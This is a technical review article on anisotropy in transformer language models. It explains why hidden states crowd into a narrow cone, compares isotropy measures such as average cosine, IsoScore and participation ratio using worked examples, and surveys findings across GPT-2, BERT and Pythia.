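# Anisotropy in transformer language models: why hidden states crowd into a narrow cone, and whether spreading them out makes models easier to interpret

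## Hidden states, cosine similarity and the narrow cone

Anisotropy in a language model is the tendency of its internal vectors to point in similar directions, or to vary along only a few directions, instead of spreading evenly. The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, computes a vector for every piece of text it processes. In many trained models, two vectors from unrelated sentences are almost parallel, and researchers describe such vectors as crowding into a narrow cone. They first treated the cone as a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work cast doubt on this view, because some of the evidence relied on fragile measurements and some models perform better when training preserves or increases the anisotropy.

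### From token to prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has a token embedding, a learned vector of d numbers, where d is the same throughout the model (768 in the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, 4,096 in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B). The token embedding of "bank" is the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

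The vectors then pass through a stack of L blocks, or layers. In each block an attention step mixes in information from other positions in the text, a small feed-forward network transforms each vector on its own, and the block adds the results to the vector it received. What a token has after a given block is its hidden state at that layer, and by now the two banks differ. Bernas and colleagues write the whole route as one formula, here with simpler symbols:

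f(w) = P( T_L( … T_1( E(w) ) … ) )

E(w) is the token embedding of token w, each T is a block and P is the prediction head. (The formula leaves out the other tokens, which enter through attention.)

The prediction head has a second set of vectors, the output embeddings, with one for each vocabulary item. Some models reuse the input embeddings for this. After a final normalisation step, the head takes the dot product of the last hidden state with each output embedding, which gives each vocabulary item a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials.

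### Directions, means and spread

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It depends on both the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both lengths, so it depends only on the angle. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

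Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) plot the cosines between random vectors from an evenly spread normal distribution, and these get closer to 0 as the number of dimensions grows. Their typical size is about 1/√d, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. An average of 0.9 between randomly paired hidden states is much higher. This average also affects how to interpret any single cosine, as Ethayarajh pointed out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), the study that brought the average random cosine into common use. A cosine of 0.95 between two occurrences of a word suggests that context has hardly changed its vector, but if random pairs average 0.99, the two occurrences are less alike than a typical pair of random words.

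The mean of a set of hidden states is the vector of their entry-by-entry averages. Centring the hidden states means subtracting this mean from each one. The covariance matrix describes how the centred vectors spread out. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the centred vectors vary along them, from most to least.

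Strictly, a set of vectors is isotropic if it has the same variance in every direction, which makes its covariance a multiple of the identity matrix. This definition doesn't depend on the mean, so a round cloud of vectors far from the origin is isotropic even though the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Much of the disagreement in the field comes from this difference between equal variance and evenly spread directions.

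### One word for three properties

Papers use "anisotropy" to mean three different things, which are an offset shared by the hidden states, a few dominant directions, and outlier coordinates. Working through one small example with each meaning shows how they differ.

Suppose that every hidden state at some layer is the sum of a fixed vector μ, the common offset, and a deviation that differs from token to token. Let the offset have squared length 9, and let the deviations have average squared length 1 and spread over many directions. The average squared length of a hidden state is then 10, by an identity that *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) applies to the hidden states of language models: mean squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the variance. For two random hidden states with deviations u and v,

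(μ + u) · (μ + v) = μ·μ + μ·u + μ·v + u·v

The first term is 9. The other three average zero, and they stay small for almost every pair because the deviations can point in so many directions (a few hundredths, if d is 4,096). Dividing by the two lengths, √10 each, gives a cosine of about 9/10, or an angle of about 26 degrees. Centring leaves only u and v, whose cosine is about 0, and doesn't change the distances between the vectors. The cone appears because cosine measures angles from the origin, and a ball of points some distance from the origin covers only a narrow range of directions.

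The average cosine depends on the length of the offset relative to the spread. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, call this ratio γ, and it is 3 in the example. When deviations are spread as widely as they are there, the average random cosine is γ²/(1 + γ²), so an average of 0.99 needs an offset about ten times the spread. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors, which is about 0.95 in the example.

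If the offset stays the same but all the deviations lie on a single line at right angles to it, half at +1 and half at −1, a random pair has a cosine of either 10/10 or 8/10, and the average is again 0.9. After centring, the cosines are +1 and −1, which average 0. The average cosine is therefore the same for the line as for the round cloud, both before and after centring, even though all the line's variance is in one direction. Rudman and Eickhoff state in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) that once the data have zero mean, the average random cosine is 0 whatever their shape.

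Both cases occur in trained models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models, including Qwen3-8B and Meta's older OPT-6.7B. Both of these have hidden states of 4,096 entries and an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between randomly chosen hidden states. At the layer they chose for comparison, two principal components held 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, while OPT-6.7B needed 3,477 components to reach the same share. Two is the lowest number their procedure can return.

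Offsets and dominant directions can point anywhere, and they generally mix many coordinates. The offset in the example might be 0.047 in each of 4,096 coordinates, or 3 in one coordinate and zero in the rest; the cosines would be the same. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that several transformers from 2018 and 2019 were close to the second case. Because a dot product is a sum over coordinates, they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed to the average random cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates, one coordinate contributed 99.6% of an average of 0.981. In XLNet's final layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the rest averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

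An outlier coordinate can affect cosine similarity through its mean or its variance, and Timkey and van Schijndel separate the two effects. A coordinate that is large but nearly constant pushes all cosines towards 1, so the differences between pairs come mostly from the remaining coordinates. If a coordinate has a mean near zero and a huge variance, it has no effect on the average cosine but largely determines which pairs look alike. The coordinates they called "rogue dimensions" had both a mean far from zero and high variance.

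### How the three coincide

The properties overlap in practice, sometimes because of the analysis and sometimes because of the model. Skipping the centring step is enough to make an offset appear as a dominant direction. In the worked example, 9 of the 10 units of average squared length lie along μ, so a decomposition of the raw vectors gives μ as the leading direction, with 90% of the total. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports this in Qwen3-0.6B, where the mean vector aligns most strongly with the top singular vector of the uncentred data (singular vectors are the equivalent of principal components when the mean isn't subtracted). Anyone who describes a direction as dominant therefore needs to say whether the data were centred.

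Massive activations produce the overlap inside the model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few extreme, nearly constant values in fixed coordinates, mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove that a single token with massive activations is enough to give the whole set of hidden states a dominant direction. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state, R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. The largest squared singular value of the matrix of hidden states is at least M + αR, and all the squared singular values sum to M + R.

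If the first of a thousand tokens has length 1,000 and the others have length 1 and no common offset of their own, then M is a million and R is 999, so a single direction carries over 99.9% of the total. This direction barely affects the average cosine between random pairs, since few pairs include the first token. Centring makes the other 999 tokens less evenly spread. The first token gives the mean a length of about 1, and subtracting that mean gives the others a common offset they did not have, with an average cosine near 1/2.

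The numbers in this illustration are plausible. Across six models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw the length of the first token's hidden state jump by factors of 1,000 to 10,000. To test the cause, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to that token in LLaMA3 8B. The entropy of the squared singular values, which is low when one direction dominates, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

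How common the overlap is depends on the model and probably on the sample of tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and finds that models with such values in their middle layers need only one or two components there to explain 50 to 90% of the variance. For Llama-3-8B, the same study reports a maximum of 30 to 40 and finds that hundreds of components are needed at every depth, which seems to conflict with the result of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues on what appears to be the same model. The likeliest explanation is that a study of word forms leaves out the start-of-text marker, where the extreme values occur. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an intermediate result. After centring, the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1 to 17% across models. This share is moderate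 compared with XLNet's, but an even share among 4,096 coordinates would be 0.02%.

### Tools that depend on the geometry

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model represents and how it uses those representations. Four of their standard tools operate on hidden states.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's hidden states to predict some property, such as the language of the text, while the model stays frozen. *Lost in State Space* (2026) keeps the model frozen so that the probe's accuracy reflects what the hidden states already contain. In principle, a linear classifier can compensate for any shift or invertible rescaling of its inputs, but with regularisation and a limited training budget it often does so only in part. Holmström and colleagues show that the variance along a direction may have little to do with content. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B,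 a probe restricted to the dominant components identified the language at chance level, while a probe on the remaining directions was right 96 to 99% of the time.

The logit lens applies the output embeddings to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as if it came from the last layer, and lists the highest-scoring vocabulary items. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, applied it to GPT-2 XL's average hidden states for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. All three lists had the same top five items, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean hidden state over general training text, fantasy gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and sports gave "victorious". The mean adds the same amount to a given word's score in every context, and if it is large enough, it determines the ranking by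 itself.

Engineers add a steering vector to hidden states at run time to change what the model writes. One way to get this vector is to average the hidden states of texts that have the desired property. Jorgensen and colleagues treat each hidden state as the sum of a multiple of the property's direction, the common offset, and noise. Averaging removes the noise but keeps the offset, so the steering vector contains both the offset and the property's direction.

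A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them. Its encoder scores every feature against the hidden state and sets nearly all the scores to zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the remaining features, each weighted by its score. Simon and colleagues split a feature's score at the start of training into w·μ, which is the same for every token, and w·(x − μ), which depends on the input x, where w is the feature's encoder weights. When γ is large, the constant part dominates, and many features are active for every token or for none.

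Researchers study whether correcting anisotropy changes task performance and whether it makes the model's features easier to read, and the two answers can differ. Centring a copy of the hidden states leaves the model unchanged, so it can only improve the analysis or a classifier built on the copy, whereas adding a term to the training loss changes the model itself. Results from Holmström and colleagues give one reason to keep the two questions separate. They compared model families and found that the two with the best transfer between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic, while one of the measures of language sharing they tested broke down on exactly those models. The families differ in training data and much else, so the good transfer can't be attributed to anisotropy, but anisotropy did not visibly harm it either.

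## How isotropy is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers have not agreed on one measure of isotropy, as Trott and Rivière note in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026). The measures give conflicting results mainly because some depend on the common offset, some on the variances around it, and some on both. Two artificial clouds of vectors, each normally distributed with 1,000 coordinates, illustrate the differences.

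In cloud A, every coordinate has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The offset has squared length 9,000 and the total variance is 1,000, so the offset is three times the spread. In cloud B, every coordinate has mean zero. One coordinate has standard deviation 100 (variance 10,000), and the other 999 have standard deviation 1. By the strict definition, A is perfectly isotropic and B is highly anisotropic.

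### Measures that respond to the mean

The average random cosine takes N random pairs of vectors and averages their cosines:

average random cosine = (1/N) · Σ cos(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The average cosine similarity is 0.9 for cloud A and 0 for cloud B, so it ranks the two clouds in the opposite order to the strict definition. In cloud B, positive and negative cosines cancel, as they did for the centred line of points in the earlier example.

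If every vector is scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all possible pairs equals the squared length of the mean vector (apart from a tiny correction for pairing vectors with themselves). It therefore measures only how strongly the vectors lean in one direction. Most vectors in cloud B are close to parallel or opposite, yet their average cosine is 0. This counts against the description of average cosine in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) as a measure of local separability between vectors.

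Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed a measure for word2vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word a single fixed vector. For a unit vector c, they add up an exponential over all word vectors v, and then compare the directions with the smallest and largest sums:

Z(c) = Σ exp(c · v)

I = min Z(c) / max Z(c)

A ratio of 1 means that no direction stands out. In the expansion of the exponential, the first-order term contains c · m, where m is the mean vector, and the second-order term contains the squared projections (c · v)². To second order, the ratio is 1 only if the mean is zero and all the singular values are equal.

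An offset and a dominant direction can each push the ratio towards 0. For a normally distributed cloud, the average of exp(c · v) is exp(c · m + s²/2), where s² is the variance along c. This gives a ratio of about 10⁻⁸² for cloud A and 10⁻²¹⁷¹ for cloud B. Both are 0 for practical purposes, so a researcher who saw only the ratio couldn't tell which problem the vectors had.

The exponential also makes the ratio depend on the overall length of the vectors. In Mu and Viswanath's data, the mean vector is about a third as long as the average word vector in both word2vec (0.69 against 2.04) and GloVe (3.15 against 8.30), but the isotropy ratio is 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. GloVe's vectors are about four times longer, which probably explains most of this gap.

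Nobody can check every direction c, so Mu and Viswanath tried only the eigenvectors of the uncentred data, which are its leading directions before any mean is subtracted. *SemPA* (2026) still uses the ratio for sentence vectors, but takes the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. Computing the covariance subtracts the mean, so its eigenvectors need not point along the offset, and the estimate can miss much of the offset's effect.

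### Measures of how evenly variance spreads

The other common measures start from the variances along the principal components, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁, …, pₙ. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest share, p₁, as its anisotropy score. This score is 0.001 for cloud A and 0.91 for cloud B.

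Another option is to count how many components it takes to reach a chosen share of the variance. Cloud A needs 900 components for 90% and 980 for 98%. Cloud B needs 1 for 90% and 781 for 98%. The jump comes from the 999 small components, which together hold 9% of the variance but only about 0.009% each. Two papers could describe cloud B as one-dimensional or as using most of its space, depending on the threshold. (Dominant directions also upset some variance-based comparisons between languages, which a later section covers.)

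Effective rank and the participation ratio avoid thresholds:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Effective rank and the participation ratio both equal 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and n when it is spread equally over all n directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio as a soft count. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D, and adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the two measures can differ when many small eigenvalues add up, because the entropy in effective rank gives them more weight. Cloud B has an effective rank of 2.5 and a participation ratio of 1.2.

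Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, designed a score that follows the strict definition. The calculation goes as follows, with the values for cloud B:

1. Rotate the data onto its principal components and list the variances λ. Cloud B has one of 10,000 and 999 of 1.
2. Rescale this list, treated as a vector, to length √n. The large entry becomes 31.6 and the others about 0.003.
3. Measure its distance from a list of n ones, which is what an isotropic cloud would give, and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(n − √n)). The result is the isotropy defect δ, here 0.998.
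4. Convert the defect into a number of evenly used dimensions, k = (n − δ²(n − √n))² / n. This is 1.21.
5. Rescale so that one dimension scores 0 and n dimensions score 1: IsoScore = (k − 1)/(n − 1). Cloud B scores 0.0002.

The formula is simpler than it looks. Multiplying out steps 2 to 4 gives a k that is exactly the participation ratio, so

IsoScore = (participation ratio − 1) / (n − 1)

In a model with 768 coordinates, an IsoScore of 0.18 corresponds to about 139 evenly used directions, so a score that looks very low can still mean that the model uses many directions.

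| Measure | Cloud A (offset, even variance) | Cloud B (no offset, one large variance) |
|---|---|---|
| Average random cosine | 0.9 | 0 |
| Partition-function ratio | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Share of variance in the top component | 0.1% | 91% |
| Components for 90% of variance | 900 | 1 |
| Components for 98% of variance | 980 | 781 |
| Effective rank | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Participation ratio | 1,000 | 1.2 |
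| IsoScore | 1 | 0.0002 |

Papers also use the name "IsoScore" for different formulas. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) uses it for a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the shares p are from uniform. It is 0 for an isotropic cloud and ln n for a line, so higher values mean less isotropy, the reverse of the original IsoScore. It equals ln n minus the logarithm of the effective rank, so it is a version of effective rank and not of the participation ratio.

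### The tests by Rudman and colleagues

Rudman and colleagues argued that every earlier measure was unsuitable. They listed six properties that a measure of isotropy should have and tested five measures on artificial data: IsoScore, the average random cosine, the partition-function ratio, the share of variance in the first k components, and an estimate of intrinsic dimension (explained below). They subtracted the absolute value of the average cosine from 1, so that a score of 1 would mean isotropic.

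The first test moved an isotropic 10-dimensional cloud away from the origin, by up to 20 in each coordinate. IsoScore stayed at 1, while the cosine score and the partition-function ratio changed with the mean. The third test raised one of ten variances from 1 to 75 and kept the mean at zero. IsoScore fell towards 0, but the cosine score did not change. In the fifth test, k of 25 coordinates had variance 1 and the rest had variance 0. IsoScore rose linearly with k, as (k − 1)/24, and the cosine score again stayed near 1.

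These three results follow from the formulas and show that the average random cosine doesn't measure equality of variance. It may still measure a common offset. The six properties come from a definition that leaves out the mean, so any measure that responds to the mean fails the first test.

The other tests are less convincing. The second multiplied all variances of a 5-dimensional cloud by the same factor, and the cosine score failed. The main text describes this cloud as having zero mean, but the appendix gives a mean of 3 in every coordinate. With zero mean, the average cosine would be 0 at every scale and the score would pass, so it failed because of the nonzero mean, as in the first test.

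The fourth test rotated a two-dimensional cloud. The eigenvectors rotate with the cloud, so the partition-function ratio should stay at e^(−0.8), or 0.449. Rudman and colleagues reported about 0.45 for the original but 0.67 after rotations of 120 and 240 degrees, and concluded that the usual approximation depends too strongly on the choice of axes. The failure looks like a coding error, because a program that reads the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of its columns would produce 0.67 after these rotations and leave the unrotated result unchanged.

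The sixth test mixed points from a line with points from a three-dimensional ball, and required a score of 0.5 when the two groups were equal in number. IsoScore gives 0.5 only if the variance along the line is three times the ball's variance in each direction.

For zero-mean data, the partition-function ratio is close to 1 only when the variances are small or nearly equal. Rudman and colleagues also state that it is close to 1 for all zero-mean data, but Cloud B is a counterexample, and so is their own third test, which used zero-mean data and which the ratio passed.

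They then applied the measures to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, four early transformers, on Wikipedia text. IsoScore was below 0.18 for every model and did not fall significantly from early to late layers, whereas earlier work using cosines had found that later layers were less isotropic. Both findings can be right if the offset, which affects cosines, grows with depth while the variances, which affect IsoScore, stay about equally uneven.

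### Sample size and IsoScore*

The average cosine between random pairs can be estimated from few samples. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. Rudman and colleagues used 250,000 pairs and found lower average cosines than earlier studies that used as few as 1,000. They attributed the difference to sampling noise, which could explain a gap of a few hundredths, but a much larger gap must have another source, such as the choice of tokens.

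Measures that use the covariance need many more. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for the bias of the participation ratio. When all coordinates are available, as they are for hidden states, it reduces to

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/true

where P is the number of vectors. With 1,000 vectors from cloud A, the participation ratio comes out near 500 instead of 1,000, and IsoScore near 0.5 instead of 1. With 100,000 vectors, IsoScore is 0.99.

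*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* computes IsoScore from 5,000 tokens per layer. With that sample size, a perfectly isotropic cloud in a model with 4,096 coordinates would score about 0.55 instead of 1. The bias is much smaller for the uneven clouds that trained models usually produce. For example, a true participation ratio of 50 would be measured as 49.5. A small sample can therefore hide how much a correction has evened out the variance, but it won't make an anisotropic model look isotropic.

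The bias is a serious problem in training, where a model sees a small batch of tokens at a time. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* introduces IsoScore* to deal with it. Before computing the eigenvalues, IsoScore* mixes the batch's covariance matrix Σ_X with a second one, Σ_S, from a much larger sample:

Σ = (1 − ζ) · Σ_X + ζ · Σ_S

The remaining steps match IsoScore's. The two scores are identical when ζ is 0, and the batch has no influence when ζ is 1. The paper's algorithm and appendix use these weights, but one passage of the main text swaps them. Rudman and Eickhoff tested the method on a 768-dimensional cloud with a true score of 0.86. The approximation from Chun and colleagues predicts an ordinary IsoScore of about 0.44 for a batch of 700 vectors. The estimates at that batch size were far more stable with a Σ_S computed from 75,000 other vectors.

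A training loss also has to be differentiable, so that an optimiser can work out how each parameter affects it. Rudman and Eickhoff say that IsoScore isn't, because it picks out the diagonal of a matrix. This is probably a limitation of the original code, since picking out entries is a linear operation and therefore differentiable, as is the participation ratio when written as (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. IsoScore* mainly adds stability, which allowed them to use it as an isotropy regulariser.

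### Which vectors, and where they are centred

A few unusual tokens can determine a variance-based score. In a set of 10,000 vectors from cloud A, adding 10,000 to one coordinate of a single vector raises that coordinate's variance by about 10,000. The whole set then has the same uneven variances as cloud B, and IsoScore drops from about 0.9 to 0.0002, while the average random cosine hardly changes. Massive activations can be about this large, so including or leaving out the first token of each text can reverse a conclusion about a layer.

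Averaging tokens also changes the measured cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* averages all the hidden states of a code sample into one vector before it compares 10,000 random pairs. Averaging ten independent vectors from cloud A keeps the full offset but cuts the variance to a tenth, so the average cosine between random pairs rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Real tokens from the same text are correlated, so the rise would be smaller, but cosines from pooled and unpooled vectors still aren't comparable.

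Centring matters even more. Without it, cloud A has a participation ratio of 1.23, almost the same as cloud B's 1.21, because the offset counts as a dominant direction. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes effective rank and the participation ratio on centred vectors for this reason.

Before computing cosines, researchers can subtract either the mean of the whole corpus or the mean of each sentence. Trott and Rivière subtract each sentence's mean, then average the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between its tokens. The centred vectors of a sentence sum to zero, so if all m of them have equal length, their average distance is always 1 + 1/(m − 1), regardless of how they spread out. Going from eight tokens to nine lowers it by 0.018. Trott and Rivière found scores 0.02 lower in multilingual models than in monolingual ones, and also found that multilingual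 models split words into more tokens, so token counts may explain some of the difference in isotropy.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position within the data, even if the data lie on a curved shape in a larger space. A long line that winds through 1,000 dimensions has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its variance could be nearly equal in every direction, in which case its IsoScore would be close to 1.

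Razzhigaev and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN, which *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* also uses. For each vector, TwoNN divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. If the data locally fill d dimensions evenly, the fraction of vectors whose ratio exceeds r is r^(−d), and TwoNN fits this curve to estimate d. Half of the ratios are above 2 on a line, but half are above only 1.07 in ten dimensions, because the two distances tend to be more nearly equal when d is larger.

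Unequal variances have little effect on neighbour-based estimates of intrinsic dimension. Rudman and colleagues generated three two-dimensional clouds in which one variance was 1, 3 or 75 times the other. A different estimator of this type gave 2.0 for all three, while the k in IsoScore's fourth step fell from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.03. Clouds A and B both have an intrinsic dimension of 1,000, though no realistic sample would be large enough to recover it.

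### Choosing a measure

The average cosine between random pairs of hidden states and the length of the mean vector relative to the average vector length both measure how far a common offset makes unrelated states point the same way. IsoScore and the participation ratio measure how evenly the variation around the mean is spread across the available directions. They need centred data with many more tokens than coordinates. Effective rank suits studies of weak directions, which may carry content even when their share of the variance is small. Studies that count principal components should report the counts for at least two variance thresholds or, better, give the full list of eigenvalues.

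None of these identifies an outlier coordinate, because a dominant direction can mix many coordinates. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen text encoders in several ways, including IsoScore, the average random cosine and the participation ratio. The share of variance in the single largest coordinate was the measure that predicted where other similarity functions would beat cosine, and its linear correlation with the gain was 0.95. In cloud B this share is 91%. A random rotation would reduce it to about 1% and leave IsoScore unchanged. The similarity functions that did best in Parupudi's comparison work coordinate by coordinate, which is probably why a measure tied to the coordinates predicted their advantage.

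## What surveys of trained models have found

Many studies measure the hidden states of published models without altering them. These surveys can show how common anisotropy is, where in a model it occurs and when it develops in training. They can't isolate its cause, because published models differ in size, training data and architecture all at once. They also can't show that anisotropy harms a model, since an anisotropic model that performs poorly may do so for other reasons. Some of their findings appear to conflict, usually because the studies used different measures or sampled different tokens.

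### The first profiles by layer

Ethayarajh's survey, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, covered two transformers, BERT and GPT-2, and ELMo, an older recurrent model. He ran sentences from public text-similarity datasets through each model and kept words that occurred in at least five contexts. He then estimated each layer's average random cosine from 1,000 sampled words.

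The average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words was above zero in almost every layer and generally rose with depth. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. But in BERT it was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. The only layer with an average near zero was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its characters and uses no context. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. The comparison isn't enough to show this, because many other things change between the input layer and the later ones. He also cited earlier work that found anisotropy in word2vec's skip-gram vectors, which use no context either.

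He mainly wanted to know how much a word's vector changes with its context. One of his measures was self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts. A high average cosine between random words inflates self-similarity, so he subtracted that average at each layer. After this adjustment, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer the vectors looked almost entirely specific to their contexts.

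Subtraction removes the inflation but also shrinks the scale. Suppose that hidden states consist of a common offset plus widely spread deviations of similar length, as in the first worked example. If a is the average random cosine and ρ is the cosine between two occurrences of a word after centring, then

raw cosine = a + ρ(1 − a)

adjusted cosine = ρ(1 − a)

A centred similarity of 0.5 becomes an adjusted value of 0.2 when the offset a is 0.6, but only 0.005 when a is 0.99. Some of the decline in self-similarity with depth could therefore come from the rising offset. Centring the hidden states, or dividing the adjusted value by 1 − a, would avoid this effect.

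The same ceiling affects another well-known result of the survey. Ethayarajh calculated what share of the total squared length of a word's contextual vectors lay along a single direction, then subtracted the share for random words as a baseline. On average, less than 5% remained in every layer of every model, which he took as evidence that no single fixed vector could stand in for a word's contextual vectors. In the notes to his code, he explains that the shares in the accompanying files are high because he had not yet subtracted the baseline. In GPT-2's last layer, random vectors are nearly parallel, so the baseline must be close to 1 and almost nothing could remain after subtraction, even if all of a word's vectors pointed the same way.

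### Clusters within the cone

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) asked why models such as BERT perform well even though most of their vectors are so similar. They found that the hidden states form isolated clusters and low-dimensional curved surfaces. Once they centred each cluster on its own mean, the vectors inside it looked close to isotropic. On this view, the vectors appear to form a narrow cone because their angles are measured from the origin rather than from the centre of each cluster.

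Rajaee and Pilehvar obtained a different result for GPT-2 in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021). They clustered the hidden states with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and then subtracted each cluster's mean from its vectors. This made the hidden states of BERT and RoBERTa almost isotropic, but those of GPT-2 remained far from isotropic. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggested that the results conflicted because they had measured isotropy with the partition-function ratio, whereas Cai and colleagues had used cosine similarity.

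This explanation fits the mathematics, since only the partition-function ratio still responds to uneven variance after centring. GPT-2's clusters could have failed because they contain a dominant direction, possibly from an outlier coordinate, or because GPT-2's vectors are longer. Cai and colleagues' result still matters for offsets, because it suggests that subtracting one global mean may be wrong when groups of tokens have different means.

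### Decoders, encoders and training

Razzhigaev and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through decoders, such as GPT-2 and Llama, where each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and encoders, such as BERT, where each token can draw on the whole text. At each layer, they subtracted the mean and calculated the share of variance in the top principal component.

The decoders, which included OPT, Llama 2, GPT-J and Falcon, had a bell-shaped profile, with the largest shares in the middle layers. The encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had similar shares at all depths. Ethayarajh found that GPT-2's anisotropy was highest in the last layer. Both findings can be right, because GPT-2's offset can be largest in the last layer while a single direction dominates most in the middle layers.

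Massive activations may explain the bell shape. They occur mainly in the middle layers of decoders, where a few first tokens could alone produce the dominant direction. Repeating the measurement without first tokens and delimiters would test this.

Razzhigaev and colleagues also followed two decoders, Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, through training and found that the top component's share grew and then levelled off. In six models from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families, intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply at first and then declined. Three different estimators gave similar curves. The turning point did not correspond to the warm-up period, when engineers gradually raise the learning rate. The models kept improving while their intrinsic dimension fell, so a more compact set of hidden states isn't in itself a sign of damage.

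Encoders and decoders have different training objectives, so the contrast between them does not show that the direction of attention causes the difference. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, compared Llama models with versions that other researchers had trained further to attend in both directions. In all layers, the average similarity between random words was higher in the two-way versions. The extra training could have contributed to this, but the result is evidence against the idea that two-way attention keeps hidden states from forming a cone.

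### The large Pythia models

By 2024, many researchers assumed that every transformer was anisotropic. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) presented counterexamples from Pythia, a family of decoders with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI released Pythia for studies of this kind, along with its training data and checkpoints (snapshots of the models from throughout training).

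The first of Machina and Mercer's two main measures was the average cosine between hidden states. They computed it for five model sizes on 425 million sentences from the training data, though they used only part of this text for Pythia-6.9B. They could include every pair of hidden states because the average can be calculated from the mean of the states after each is scaled to length 1.

In the final layer of Pythia-6.9B, the average cosine was 0.14, but between occurrences of the same token it was 0.50. By the earlier formula for raw cosines, 0.50 becomes about 0.42 after centring. Tokens therefore remain recognisable in that layer, but their vectors change considerably with context.

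Pythia-1.4B and especially Pythia-6.9B had high average cosines in their middle layers, followed by a sharp drop in the last block and the final normalisation. The two smallest models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, had low average cosines in the middle and a sharp jump at the end. Pythia-410M stayed fairly low in most layers. The large models are therefore counterexamples to the claim that transformers' final hidden states lie in a narrow cone, but they don't rule out a cone in earlier layers. Their high middle-layer cosines are also consistent with the growing middle-layer anisotropy that Razzhigaev and colleagues saw in Pythia-2.8B.

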